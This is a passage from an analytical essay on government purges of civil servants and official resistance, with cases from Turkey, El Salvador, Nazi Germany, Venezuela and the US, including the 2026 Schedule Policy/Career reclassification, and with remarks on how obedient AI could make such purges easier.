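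Part of Turkey's armed forces tried and failed to overthrow President Erdoğan on 15 July 2016. The next day, the council that appoints and oversees judges announced the suspension of 2,745 judges and prosecutors, and police began arresting them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Turkey* (2016). The government accused them of following Fethullah Gülen, a cleric in the United States. It blamed Gülen for the coup attempt, but he denied any part in it. In August the council dismissed 2,847 suspended judges and prosecutors in one meeting, according to Sirikli's *More than 2,800 judges, prosecutors dismissed in Turkey*.

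The government used emergency decrees to dismiss people from the rest of the state. The state of emergency it declared on 20 July let it issue decrees with the force of law without parliament's prior consent, and the first took effect on 23 July. By December more than 100,000 public servants, including soldiers, teachers and judges, had lost their jobs, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016). Many found their names on lists attached to the decrees. The Venice Commission's *Turkey* (2016) notes that these lists appeared so fast that the people on them cannot have had even minimal procedural safeguards. Euronews (2018) reported that a single decree of 8 July 2018 dismissed 18,632 people.

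Much of the preparation was already done. On 19 July the council's deputy head, Mehmet Yılmaz, said an investigation had been under way for two years. The government had turned on Gülen's followers after December 2013, when corruption allegations involved ministers and Erdoğan's family. It transferred or investigated many of them, but the Venice Commission reports that these measures had limited effect, allegedly because Gülenists inside the state secretly obstructed them. Counted from the start of that conflict, the removals took more than two and a half years. In July 2016 the government gained emergency powers and could act on names it already had.

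It also had people willing to act. Erdoğan's supporters dominated the council, which even suspended five of its own members, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper. One lawyer told Human Rights Watch that a 13-page decision to jail a client and others appeared ten minutes after the judge announced it.

Getting a job back took far longer than losing it. An appeals commission began reviewing cases only in December 2017. When it closed in January 2023, it had approved 17,960 of 127,292 applications (14%). These figures come from the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*, which is critical of the government.

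El Salvador's purge was smaller and even faster. President Nayib Bukele's party won the legislative election of February 2021, and the new assembly first met on 1 May. Within hours it had replaced the attorney general and all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the country's constitutional court. WOLA (2021), a Latin America human rights group, notes that the judges had repeatedly ruled against Bukele's use of his powers and that the attorney general was investigating some of his ministers. Morales Iglesias (2021) reported that the assembly removed the attorney general by 64 votes to 7, minutes after swearing in the new judges. The official gazette published the changes the same day, according to Directorio Legislativo's *El Salvador*.

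Bukele's party and its allies could therefore count on more than three-quarters of the 84 deputies. They needed only six replacements and had them ready. The deputies accused the judges of issuing unconstitutional rulings, but the human rights federation FIDH objected that a dismissal must rest on specific grounds already set out in law. The five judges declared their own removal unconstitutional. El Faro's *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* (2021) recounts that police officers nevertheless escorted the new judges to their offices. If the police had sided with the old judges, the assembly might have faced a stand-off like the one over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, despite having the votes.

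Adolf Hitler had been chancellor of Germany for 67 days when his government enacted the *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* on 7 April 1933. The law let the government dismiss officials even where existing law gave no grounds, according to the text in German History in Documents and Images. Its main targets were Jews and political opponents of the Nazis. Hitler's cabinet could pass it alone because the Enabling Act had let the government make laws without parliament two weeks earlier. A second law of the same day placed Reich lieutenants with executive powers over the federal states, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *April 1933*, so state governments could not protect their own officials.

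The Nazis had no list of names like Turkey's, but they had the policy ready. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, had called for the exclusion of Jews from the civil service as early as 1924. Since the law described categories of people, the purge depended on officials in each office who would work out which colleagues belonged to them. It was also incomplete at first. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* lists early exemptions for war veterans, officials in service since August 1914, and those who had lost a father or son in the First World War. Frick then issued further regulations that forced more Jews out.

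### Why loyal staff are often less able

Leaders who can dismiss people this easily may still hesitate, because someone has to take over the work immediately. If they choose the new staff for loyalty, they usually have to accept less ability, which is known as the loyalty-competence trade-off.

The trade-off between skill and loyalty depends on how many candidates have both. Suppose a hundred people in a country can run a complex tax audit, and ten of them would misuse one against the leader's critics. A leader who needs five auditors can find enough people who are both able and loyal, but if he needs fifty, the other forty will lack one or the other. This is why a leader can easily fill a single post with a capable ally, as Fidesz did with the post of prosecutor general, but not a whole tax office.

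Some leaders also prefer less able staff even when better ones are available. In *A Costly Commitment*, Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni argue that populist politicians win votes with simple promises that voters can easily check, and then want to keep those promises whatever the circumstances. Expert officials will point out that a promise is unaffordable or won't work, and may obstruct it, while non-experts are more likely to carry it out. Officials with poor prospects elsewhere also have more to fear from losing the leader's favour.

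Replacing people sets the work back even when the newcomers are just as talented, because they don't know the files, the suppliers or the history of a case. It may also discourage everyone who comes later. The theory paper *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) models politicians and voters, but its argument extends to career officials. People work hard to build a good reputation if it helps them keep their jobs. If each new government is going to replace them anyway, they have less reason to try, and their mediocre work gives the next government a reason to replace them.

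However, officials who dislike a government's aims may put in less effort, so some loyalty can improve performance. If the dismissed officials were political appointees, a government that then hired on merit could also end up with better staff.

How much the trade-off restrains a leader depends on what the office does. A government that relies on oil revenue needs its oil company to produce oil, but it may care much less whether a court that tries its opponents handles commercial law well.

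### Venezuela's oil company

The case of Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), the state oil company, shows that a leader may accept a large loss of expertise to remove opponents. In December 2002, many of its managers and workers joined a general strike that aimed to force President Hugo Chávez from office. The strike failed, and over the following months the company dismissed about 18,000 people, nearly half its workforce. They included three-quarters of the engineers, 70% of the research scientists and half of the refinery employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela's Oil Workers Moving On*.

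The strike caused most of that winter's collapse in output, before the mass dismissals. Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* reported that production fell from 3.2 million barrels a day to 340,000 during the strike, when the company had dismissed only about 800 people. The Los Angeles Times puts the lowest point at 700,000, which is still a loss of most production.

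Output then recovered faster than many analysts had expected. By February 2003 the company had dismissed up to 12,000 of its 38,000 workers and called in retirees, and the government put production at 1.9 million barrels a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that in March, when the government was claiming a full recovery, strikers and independent analysts put production at only about 2 million barrels a day but agreed that it was rising. The company had regained more than half its old production within weeks, using retirees and the workers who had stayed.

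In late 2005 the company's output had still not fully recovered to its late 2002 level, and the Los Angeles Times called the mass firings an important factor. The government blamed the strikers. BNamericas' *Minister* quotes the oil minister, Rafael Ramírez, as saying that they had done more damage than an occupying army. The company also blamed the strike for damage to some older wells, which needed constant injections of water, steam or gas. The firings and the strike may both have contributed, since a company short of engineers would also have had more trouble repairing damaged wells.

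The firings explain less of what came later. Caracas Chronicles' *The Revolution Annihilated Oil Workers* (2019) dates the constant decline in production from 2012, nine years after the firings. The Baker Institute, a policy centre at Rice University, thinks the firings left the company with limited capabilities, but it also blames nationalisation, how much money the state took out of the company, and the wider economy. On this evidence, it took weeks to replace the people who kept oil flowing but years to replace the technical staff, if they ever were replaced.

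Chávez accepted that cost. The alternative was to leave the country's main source of income with people who had used it to try to force him from office.

### What studies of turnover have found

The losses on both sides of the trade-off can be measured, at least for some jobs. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) estimated what a government loses by keeping officials from the other party in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*. They matched the personnel records of American federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, and linked contracts for services and works to more than 15,000 procurement officers. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those under other presidents.

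Officers' contracts had higher cost overruns when the president was from the other party, by about 1% of a contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late. The officers' workload and the type of contracts they handled did not change with the president, and staff surveys pointed to lower morale as the likely cause. A government that replaced all these officers with equally able supporters might therefore save about 1% on their contracts, but it would lose that saving if the supporters were even slightly worse at the job.

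Bellodi and colleagues studied governments that do replace people. Using data on more than 8,000 Italian municipalities from 1998 to 2020, they compared places where a populist candidate for mayor had narrowly won with places where one had narrowly lost, which should be similar in most other ways. Under populist mayors, turnover among senior managers was higher by half the usual rate, and most of the extra departures were dismissals or other forced exits rather than resignations in protest. The share of managers with a university degree was 13.1 percentage points lower, and the share of contracts that went over budget rose by 5.3 points, from an average of less than 10%.

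But these results can't show how much of the overspending came from the new managers, because populist mayors also brought different policies and were less likely to have held the office before. The change in managers also involved few people. Only 15% of municipalities had any senior managers, typically about four, so a fall of 13 points means roughly one fewer graduate for every two of those towns.

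Two studies of schools come closer to isolating the effect of replacing staff. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) uses close mayoral elections in Brazil, where a new party in office tends to replace staff at all levels, including in municipal schools. Test scores in those schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower after a change of party. The effect is small, but Brazilian mayors replace school staff in peacetime and can plan for it. *The Role of Bureaucratic Purges in Shaping Public Service Provision* (Bodrumlu, 2024), a master's thesis on Turkey, compares districts that lost more teachers in the purge with districts that lost fewer. The dismissals lowered scores on the high school entrance exam by 4.64 to 7.37%, depending on the model.

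Bodrumlu found no such damage from the dismissal of police officers. Overall crime did not change significantly, and recorded property crime fell where the police lost more officers, perhaps because fewer police record fewer crimes. Yet the two purges were almost the same size, with the Stockholm Center for Freedom counting 34,636 dismissals from the police and 34,393 from the education ministry. Bodrumlu suggests that the effects differed because police officers were easier to replace. The government had begun removing Gülenists from the police well before the coup attempt, and rival factions within the force could take over their work, whereas a school that loses a mathematics teacher has to find another.

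The Turkish courts did not have enough trained replacements. By November 2019 the government had dismissed 3,926 judges and prosecutors, and had recruited at least 9,323 since the coup attempt. Reuters' *Special Report* (2020) calculated that at least 45% of the country's roughly 21,000 judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less. Hakkı Köylü, a ruling-party lawmaker who chaired parliament's justice commission, admitted that some recruits had started work without adequate training. In one simple dispute over a small debt, a young judge asked one of the lawyers to help write the verdict.

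These counts and anecdotes can't separate the effect of inexperience from that of the caseload, which included investigations of more than half a million people. They also don't show whether the government minded the inexperience. Turkey's leaders seem to have had obedient courts well before the new judges gained experience. A retired judge told Reuters that young judges in the top criminal courts "come under such pressure, and get crushed". This makes for bad trials, but it may help a government that wants convictions. One defence lawyer stopped researching the judges in a case because he assumed they were all pro-government.

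Loyal replacements can also make an office worse for reasons that have little to do with skill. Adiguzel, Kaba and Koyuncu (2024), in *From Elected to Appointed*, studied Turkish municipalities where the central government had replaced elected mayors with its own appointees. The appointees put contracts out to competitive auction at nearly half the rate of elected mayors and relied more on exceptional legal provisions. They may have been able to hold auctions but had less reason to, because local voters could not remove them.

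### What AI would change

AI would mainly reduce the disruption from vacant posts. In the example of the fifty auditors, the leader could find only ten replacements who were both able and loyal. If an AI system could do the audits and would obey the leader, he could use as many copies as he needed, all equally able. The copies wouldn't need years of training either. The judge who couldn't write a verdict could get a competent draft from an AI system in minutes, and a dismissed official's replacement could ask it about the files.

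AI would help less where the work is physical or where the knowledge is in people's heads. PDVSA's retirees could restart equipment because they had worked with it before. Software could help a newcomer with the manuals, but somebody would still have to go to the wells, and nobody may ever have written down how a particular old well behaves. AI can replace staff soonest in offices that mostly handle documents, such as tax offices, benefits agencies and much of the court system.

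It is not known how many purges the fear of losing staff has prevented, because the record consists only of purges that went ahead. Erdoğan dismissed tens of thousands of teachers, and Chávez dismissed half the staff of the state oil company, so this fear does not stop a determined leader. But both acted after an attempt to overthrow them, when their supporters would tolerate a great deal of disruption. A leader without such a crisis has to worry more about late pensions and closed public offices. If AI kept those services running, that leader would need less of an excuse for a mass dismissal.

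AI would do little to speed up the removals themselves. The assembly in San Salvador needed a few hours, and software could hardly have shortened that meaningfully. At most, it could speed up the preparation. Turkey's judicial council spent two years on its investigation, and an AI system that could search officials' messages and records might produce a list in days, though probably with many wrong names on it. AI could not have given Erdoğan emergency powers or Bukele three-quarters of the assembly, and the new Salvadoran judges would still have needed the police to let them in.

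## How far foot-dragging by officials slows a government

Most governments keep most of the officials they inherit. Those officials may still delay a leader by dragging their feet on orders they object to, and this delay is much of what Schneier and Sanders meant by "ballast". But if inherited officials usually do as they are told, replacing them with AI removes a smaller obstacle than the premise about staff implies.

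### Ways to object

Officials who dislike an order have several options, which differ in how long they delay the government and whether they are legal.

| What the official does | What it costs the government | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Voices objections | Hours or days of argument before the decision | Part of the job |
| Delays | Weeks or months per task, until a superior notices | A breach of duty if the order is lawful |
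| Makes minimal effort | The time someone else needs to redo the work | A breach of duty if the order is lawful |
| Leaks | Nothing at first, then whatever courts, journalists or legislators can cause | Depends on the material and on who receives it |
| Refuses openly | The time needed to find someone willing | A duty if the order is plainly illegal, otherwise grounds for dismissal |
| Resigns | A vacancy | Lawful |

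Brehm and Gates, in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, use the term "dissent shirking" for officials who don't do their work because they oppose the policy. Sabotage goes further, because the official produces something harmful, such as a draft rule that a court is sure to strike down. Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, point out that the two overlap, since not carrying out a policy can be enough to wreck it.

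An official who refuses to break the law is following a rule that also binds the government. But secretly stalling a lawful policy puts the official's private opinion above an elected government's, and Schuster and colleagues accept that this can undermine democracy rather than protect it. Leaks can expose lawbreaking or obstruct a lawful policy. American law generally protects an employee who reports lawbreaking to an inspector general, but not one who gives classified documents to a newspaper.

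There are few figures for the time lost, and some come from people who want to abolish officials' job protection. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Donald Trump, collected complaints from political appointees in his first administration. One complaint was that about a dozen staff at the Department of Labor said they needed a year to draft a priority regulation. The institute thinks a competent private lawyer could have drafted it in two or three weeks. Appointees at the Department of Education said they had to do most of the work of writing regulations themselves because the drafts from career staff were so poor.

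The institute heard only one side, and some of the delay may have come from the work needed to make a regulation survive a lawsuit. Even if the complaints are accurate, they describe delays of months on individual rules. The institute also concedes that most career employees follow orders diligently.

### Most officials comply

Academic research largely supports that concession. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, studied how senior career officials at four American agencies responded to Ronald Reagan, who wanted much less regulation than they were used to enforcing. She found hardly any resistance at the highway safety and food agencies, and most of the leaks at the food agency came from Reagan's own appointees and outside consultants. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division argued with their new superiors, and more of them left than at the other agencies.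 But those who stayed presented the administration's cases in court as strongly as they could. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was the only agency of the four where a group of "mavericks" leaked repeatedly, and most of their colleagues cooperated.

Many of these officials believed their job was to advise and then carry out the decision. Others feared losing their posts. Reagan's appointees also left them few chances to resist. At the EPA, the appointees wrote regulations in the administrator's own office and kept career staff out of meetings, so the staff, as Golden observes, couldn't leak what was said there. They also sent troublesome officials to windowless rooms in distant cities and gave them no meaningful work.

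Kucinskas and Zylan (2023), in *Walking the Moral Tightrope*, found much the same under President Trump, who openly accused the civil service of plotting against him. They conducted 127 interviews with middle- and high-ranking officials in three waves between March 2017 and March 2020. Most officials were unhappy with the administration, but most tried to comply with it anyway. Those with support from supervisors or colleagues were more likely to dissent or quietly delay an initiative, but supervisors seldom gave that support, so resistance had little chance to spread. A few officials said they had deliberately slowed work they thought harmful, according to an article about the interviews on the syndication site ArcaMax.

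In *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump* (2025), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Kucinskas describes how little an objection could achieve. A senior EPA official questioned an unusual request from the agency's head and was told that the decision was not hers to make, although it was supposed to be part of her job. After she raised several such questions, her superiors took away some of her powers and let somebody else sign, so her resistance delayed them only about as long as it took to find another signer.

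Some of the slowness described in these interviews came from confusion and fear rather than opposition. One official in international affairs, whom Kucinskas calls Yasin Abadi, received contradictory wishes from different appointees and had seen colleagues punished for missteps. He wanted to support the appointees but did little because that was safer. AI that told officials what the president wanted, as Rozenshtein imagines, might get more work out of someone like Abadi without replacing him.

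It is hard to know how typical these officials were. Kucinskas and Zylan deliberately interviewed many people in the most contentious agencies, which should have made resistance look more common than it was. But people who were secretly obstructing their superiors had good reason not to tell a stranger. Kucinskas said in a talk reported by The Scarlet & Black, a student newspaper, that the political climate had shaped who took part. According to Page's (2026) review of her book *The Loyalty Trap*, she concludes that democratic backsliding can happen "more quickly and more seamlessly than most Americans would suppose".

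Brehm and Gates used surveys, observational studies and administrative records from federal, state and local government to study what makes officials work hard. They found that the main influences were the kind of job, fellow employees and the public the officials served, while supervisors' power to punish mattered little. This suggests that a new leader would not get much extra effort out of unwilling officials by threatening them. But inherited staff can still be very useful to that leader, because the findings also suggest that a tax office will go on collecting taxes under almost any government without being threatened.

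Captors have relied on the officials they inherited. Nearly all the officials who applied Germany's purge law of April 1933 had served the Weimar Republic. Fidesz left most of the lower-level staff in Hungary's ministries in place. Leaders who distrust the staff they inherit can also set up a parallel workforce. Hugo Chávez built a military structure alongside Venezuela's civilian administration, and Mexico's government hired more than 19,000 former party members and sympathisers, called Servants of the Nation, to deal with the public directly. Recruiting a parallel workforce takes time, but it lets the leader avoid a dispute with the existing staff.

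All this counts against the premise that staff are the main obstacle, at least for orders that officials accept as legitimate. Officials in Golden's study accepted most of their orders as legitimate. One told her that staff had a responsibility to help change policy if the change was "not outside the law and morality". Officials may still refuse to investigate an elected president's opponents, even if they would follow his order to weaken a pollution rule they believe in.

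### What officials say they would do

Schuster and colleagues asked about something closer to that case when they surveyed federal officials in Brazil between July and September 2017. The president, Michel Temer, had taken over after his predecessor's impeachment and had recently been caught on tape apparently discussing bribes. The researchers asked officials to imagine that management insisted on a policy they were convinced was against the public interest and could cause society significant harm, and to say how often they would respond in various ways.

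About 64% of the officials surveyed said they would often or always try to talk management out of the policy. About 38% would privately urge colleagues not to carry it out, 30% would inform outside groups or the media, 25% would quietly disobey, and 24% would look for ways to undermine the policy inside their agency. About 12% would take all four of these covert steps. Only 7.5% would rarely or never object in any form.

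These shares are much higher than the "few" who slow-walked work under Trump. One reason may be that the imagined policy was worse than most of what the American officials faced. Another is that it is easier to say you would disobey in a questionnaire than to do it at work. A third of the Brazilians said they would "often" or always quit. Since nobody can quit the same job often, the answers are better read as a sign of how officials felt than as a prediction of what they would do. Only 15% of the 26,616 officials invited replied, and Schuster and colleagues advise caution about the percentages.

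Officials whose superiors watched their work closely, and those who thought they would be easy to dismiss, were less willing to sabotage a policy. If close supervision is the cause, AI that monitors officials could weaken their resistance even if they kept their jobs. However, Schuster and colleagues note that an earlier survey of American officials, by Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander (2020), found that the risk of punishment had no significant effect.

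The Brazilian officials who were most willing to quit were also more willing to speak up and to commit sabotage. If they do quit, a leader who waits will be rid of the staff most likely to resist without having to dismiss them. About a quarter of the American officials Kucinskas spoke to left during Trump's first term. Some of the others felt unable to leave because they had student loans or were close to retirement.

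### Orders that leaders never give

Studies of compliance can only count orders that somebody gave. Suppose a president wants the tax authority to audit fifty of his critics but never asks, because he expects the commissioner to refuse and somebody to tell a newspaper. A researcher who interviews the staff that year will find them obedient, because they received no such order to resist.

If leaders give only the orders they expect officials to carry out, officials will carry out nearly all of them, whether or not they would have refused anything worse. Evidence of compliance is therefore consistent with the threat of refusal deterring leaders. That threat may work even when few officials would resist, since a leader usually can't tell in advance which ones would.

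Richard Nixon's dealings with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, show how refusal can stop an abuse and how easily it can stay hidden. According to Government Executive (2014), Nixon's first IRS commissioner, Randolph Thrower, asked to see him to warn that White House staff were pressing the agency to audit anti-war leaders, civil rights activists, journalists and Democratic members of Congress. Thrower never got the meeting and lost his job in June 1971. Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997) describes a tape on which Nixon made clear he wanted a commissioner who would pursue his enemies and spare his friends. The post went to Johnnie Walters, who later said he learned of these expectations only after he was in the job.

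On 11 September 1972, the president's counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of about 575 people, including staff and donors of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election. Time's *More Evidence* reports that Walters told Dean it would be "disastrous" to act on the request. The treasury secretary, George Shultz, told Walters to do nothing, and both men resisted further pressure from Dean. According to Tax Notes, a tax journal, Dean complained to Nixon on 15 September that Walters had been "a disappointment". A congressional investigation later found that the IRS had not harassed the people on the list.

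Replacing the commissioner had therefore gained the White House nothing on this point in almost fifteen months. In advice to the president's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, quoted in Tax Notes, Dean blamed the White House's failure to get Nixon's supporters into the IRS. It had failed because a 1952 reform had abolished all but one of the agency's political appointments. Even the commissioners Nixon chose had resisted pressure to give career posts to particular people.

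The list also shows the limits of the deterrence reply, since the White House still asked. The IRS didn't refuse everything, either. A unit called the Special Service Staff, set up in 1969, used tax records to compile files on more than 11,000 groups and individuals, according to The Week's *The IRS as a political weapon*. Time adds that the president's aides sometimes had more success with other requests. Walters had the backing of a cabinet member, and the request he received was hard to mistake for ordinary tax work, but an official asked to open one more file may never face so clear a choice.

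For months almost nobody knew that Walters had refused. He kept the list locked away and took it with him when he stepped down in May 1973. The Herald, a newspaper in Jasper, Indiana, reported that neither he nor Shultz had told the Justice Department, and that the list came to light only when congressional staff began investigating. Without the Watergate investigation, his refusal might never have been recorded, so officials have probably refused more often than the known cases show.

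Disclosure is usually slower than refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues include among the scandals exposed by insiders the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, some of which had been running for years. A leak can end an abuse or lead to reform, but it cannot prevent the abuse that came before it. Leaks protect people mainly if the fear of being exposed stops an order at the start.

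### Looking for deterrence

Direct evidence of deterrence would be a tape or memo in which a leader drops a plan because officials might refuse to carry it out or might reveal it. Such records are rare because leaders have little reason to write down abuses they decided against. Dean's advice comes close because it shows the White House working out where the staff stood in its way, but it concerns plans Dean still hoped to carry out.

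We could learn more by comparing agencies. If officials in some agencies lost their job protection while those in similar agencies kept it, and improper orders rose only in the first group, that would suggest the protection had been restraining leaders. The comparison would work best if the officials lost protection for an unrelated reason, such as a court ruling on pensions or contracts. Otherwise, the same leader might have removed the protection and issued the orders as parts of one plan, and the officials' fear of dismissal might have had little to do with the increase.

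Researchers could also look at where leaders send sensitive work. When Reagan's appointees wrote regulations themselves, they may have expected trouble from the career staff or just wanted the work done faster. If a government left routine business to its ordinary staff and gave only legally doubtful tasks to a small trusted group, fear of refusal would be the likelier explanation. Automation may provide a similar test if old software or procurement contracts delay AI in some offices by years.

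Until someone finds such evidence, the size of the deterrent is a matter of judgement. The compliance studies give good reason to think that replacing staff with AI would save a leader only a modest amount of time on lawful policies. They are much less informative about an order to investigate a rival's donors, where the benefit to the leader might be that he dares to give the order at all.

An improper order is less likely to leak when fewer people know about it. Suppose fifty officials have to know, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 64%. If AI did the work of 45 of them and did not itself report the order, five people would know, and the chance of a leak would fall to about 10%. These figures are rough because real officials influence one another, but automation would still leave fewer people able to leak the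 order.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect officials to rely increasingly on AI for their most controversial acts, because AI will not leak. To prevent leaks, a leader would need to automate only the few jobs whose holders would otherwise have to see the list of names, not the whole tax authority.

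## The American reclassification of civil servants

Officials are less likely to refuse an improper order if their superiors can dismiss them for refusing. American law generally protects career officials from dismissal without cause, but in June 2026 President Trump removed that protection from about 8,000 of them, most of them senior. He had first tried to do so in October 2020.

### What reclassification takes away

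An agency generally needs a cause, such as misconduct, or evidence of unacceptable performance to dismiss a career official. It must give the official notice and a chance to respond. The official can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that works much like a court. The law also bans nepotism, retaliation against whistleblowers and other "prohibited personnel practices", which the Office of Special Counsel investigates.

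Congress excepted jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from some civil service protections. People in these jobs have no statutory right to appeal a dismissal, and the protections against prohibited personnel practices do not cover them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains. The Biden administration's regulations reserved the exception for political appointees. Trump applied it to career officials by moving their jobs into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career (originally Schedule F).

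| | Protected career official | After reclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for dismissal | Cause or unacceptable performance | None that the agency has to prove |
| Notice and chance to respond | Required by statute | Not required by statute |
| Appeal | Merit Systems Protection Board | None outside the agency |
| Whistleblower complaints | Office of Special Counsel | The agency's own general counsel |
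| Hiring | On merit | On merit |

The change for whistleblowers, reported by Defense One (2026), took effect in March. Agencies must still write internal policies against prohibited practices, but they will also enforce those policies themselves. Ordinary courts may not help either. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy, reads a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Fausto*, to mean that employees whom Congress left out of the appeals system cannot contest a dismissal in a district court.

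It is unclear how many jobs the exception could cover. The Congressional Research Service notes that OPM's final rule leaves the statutory phrase undefined, and that the administration's reading includes people who are "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals. That reading could cover almost anyone in a ministry's headquarters.

### Five years and seven months

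Trump signed the Schedule F order on 21 October 2020, less than two weeks before he lost the election. Few agencies had sent OPM their lists of posts to move by the time Joe Biden revoked the order in January 2021. In 2024 Biden's OPM issued a regulation that guaranteed an appeal to anyone whose job a later government reclassified against their will.

Trump restored his order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but the 2024 regulation was still in force. OPM proposed a rule to repeal it on 23 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, the government and the unions suing it then agreed to pause their case while OPM finished the rule. OPM published the final version on 6 February 2026. It had estimated that as many as 50,000 employees could lose their protection, but the order of 3 June covered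 about 8,000. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) called the order "more restrained than expected".

| Period | Length | What used the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to January 2021 | 3 months | Agencies' lists of posts, mostly unfinished |
| January 2021 to January 2025 | 4 years | Biden's presidency |
| 20 January to 23 April 2025 | 3 months | Drafting a proposed rule |
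| 23 April 2025 to 6 February 2026 | 9½ months | Public comments and OPM's answers to them |
| 6 February to 3 June 2026 | 4 months | A 30-day wait, then the president's order |
| 3 to 10 June 2026 | 1 week | Notices and paperwork |

The first conversions therefore came five years and seven months after the first order. Trump was out of office for four of those years after losing an election. In his second term the process took sixteen and a half months, nearly all of it spent putting the legal authority in place. In *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, a memo to agencies, OPM's director Kupor (2026) explained that employees in the listed posts had changed status on the day Trump signed the order. Agencies then had one week to process the change, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*.

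In Hungary and Poland, new governments gained similar power over officials within three or four months of winning an election by having parliament change the law. Trump worked under existing statutes, so he could issue the order alone, but OPM had to take public comment before repealing Biden's regulation. OPM maintains that the president could have acted without a comment period. It may have held one to make the policy easier to defend in court, and it also wanted to make other changes, such as removing the procedures for performance-based dismissals. Biden's regulation seems to have delayed the conversions by most of a year, though it could not have stopped a government that was willing to wait.

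### Who lost protection, and who may be next

The list of positions fills a 229-page appendix. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counted more than 4,800 positions at 54 agencies, some held by several people. According to Kupor, 97% were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. The share of staff affected differed greatly between agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending for the president, had 137 listed positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture had 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000.

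Bednar, a law professor who opposes the policy, thinks many of the jobs involve little policymaking, including those of lawyers, epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and managers of procurement, personnel and budgets. He argues that a leader who controls the managers can more easily control the daily work of everyone below them. This fits earlier cases such as Hungary's prosecution service, a hierarchy that could be controlled through one loyal chief.

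The first list covered well under 1% of federal employees, but later lists could follow much faster because the rule is now in place. Under the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, agency heads can ask OPM to recommend more posts to the president, who can then move them into the schedule with another order. Bednar suspects that the administration started with senior managers because they fit the statute best, and that it will add posts that fit less clearly if it wins in court.

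By August 2026 there were signs of a second round of reclassifications. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) quoted a department employee who described a search for more posts as "moving relatively fast". A week later, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026) reported that agencies were already advertising jobs as Schedule Policy/Career or as planned for conversion to it. The administration had published little about the first 8,000 conversions, and more than 50 Democratic lawmakers asked for details, according to *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (Wagner, 2026).

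### The lawsuits

No court had ruled on whether the reclassification was lawful as of the latest records of the three main lawsuits, which date from October and November 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump* covers the oldest lawsuit. The union sued on the day of Trump's inauguration, and the judge paused the case that June to wait for OPM's rule. On 7 October 2026, the government asked her to dismiss it.

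In *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, a whistleblower group and an association of federal employees and retirees are suing in the same district. Both sides finished their main written arguments on whether to dismiss the case in November. Seven affected members asked to give evidence under pseudonyms, which the government opposed. A third case, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*, is in Maryland, and two large unions dropped their own lawsuit to join it.

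Much of the delay came from a dispute over timing. In April 2025 the government argued that the courts lacked jurisdiction, partly because it had not yet enforced the policy against anyone and might never do so. After the first conversions, plaintiffs filed new complaints, and the government again sought dismissal for lack of jurisdiction. Almost 22 months after the first lawsuit, the converted officials could be fired at will while judges were still deciding whether to hear the challenges. Hungary's courts also took effective action only after ministries had been free to dismiss people for months.

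The plaintiffs have a serious statutory argument, because the president may exempt jobs from the competitive service only when "necessary" for "conditions of good administration". In *NTEU v. Horner*, a federal appeals court threw out an earlier reclassification because OPM had not shown it was needed. The White House repeated the statute's wording in the June order, but judges may require more justification than that. The plaintiffs also argue that job protection is a kind of property, which the government cannot take away without notice and a hearing. Bednar hopes these arguments will persuade lower courts but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to them.

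The administration has also dismissed some protected employees without reclassifying them, citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled against one such dismissal, writing that accepting the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge pursue a similar claim (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

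These cases may matter more than the ones about Schedule Policy/Career. If the Supreme Court held that Article II lets the president dismiss any official, he could do so without a rule, list or reclassification. The process, which took sixteen months in Trump's second attempt, would then take only as long as sending a letter.

### Cuts without reclassification

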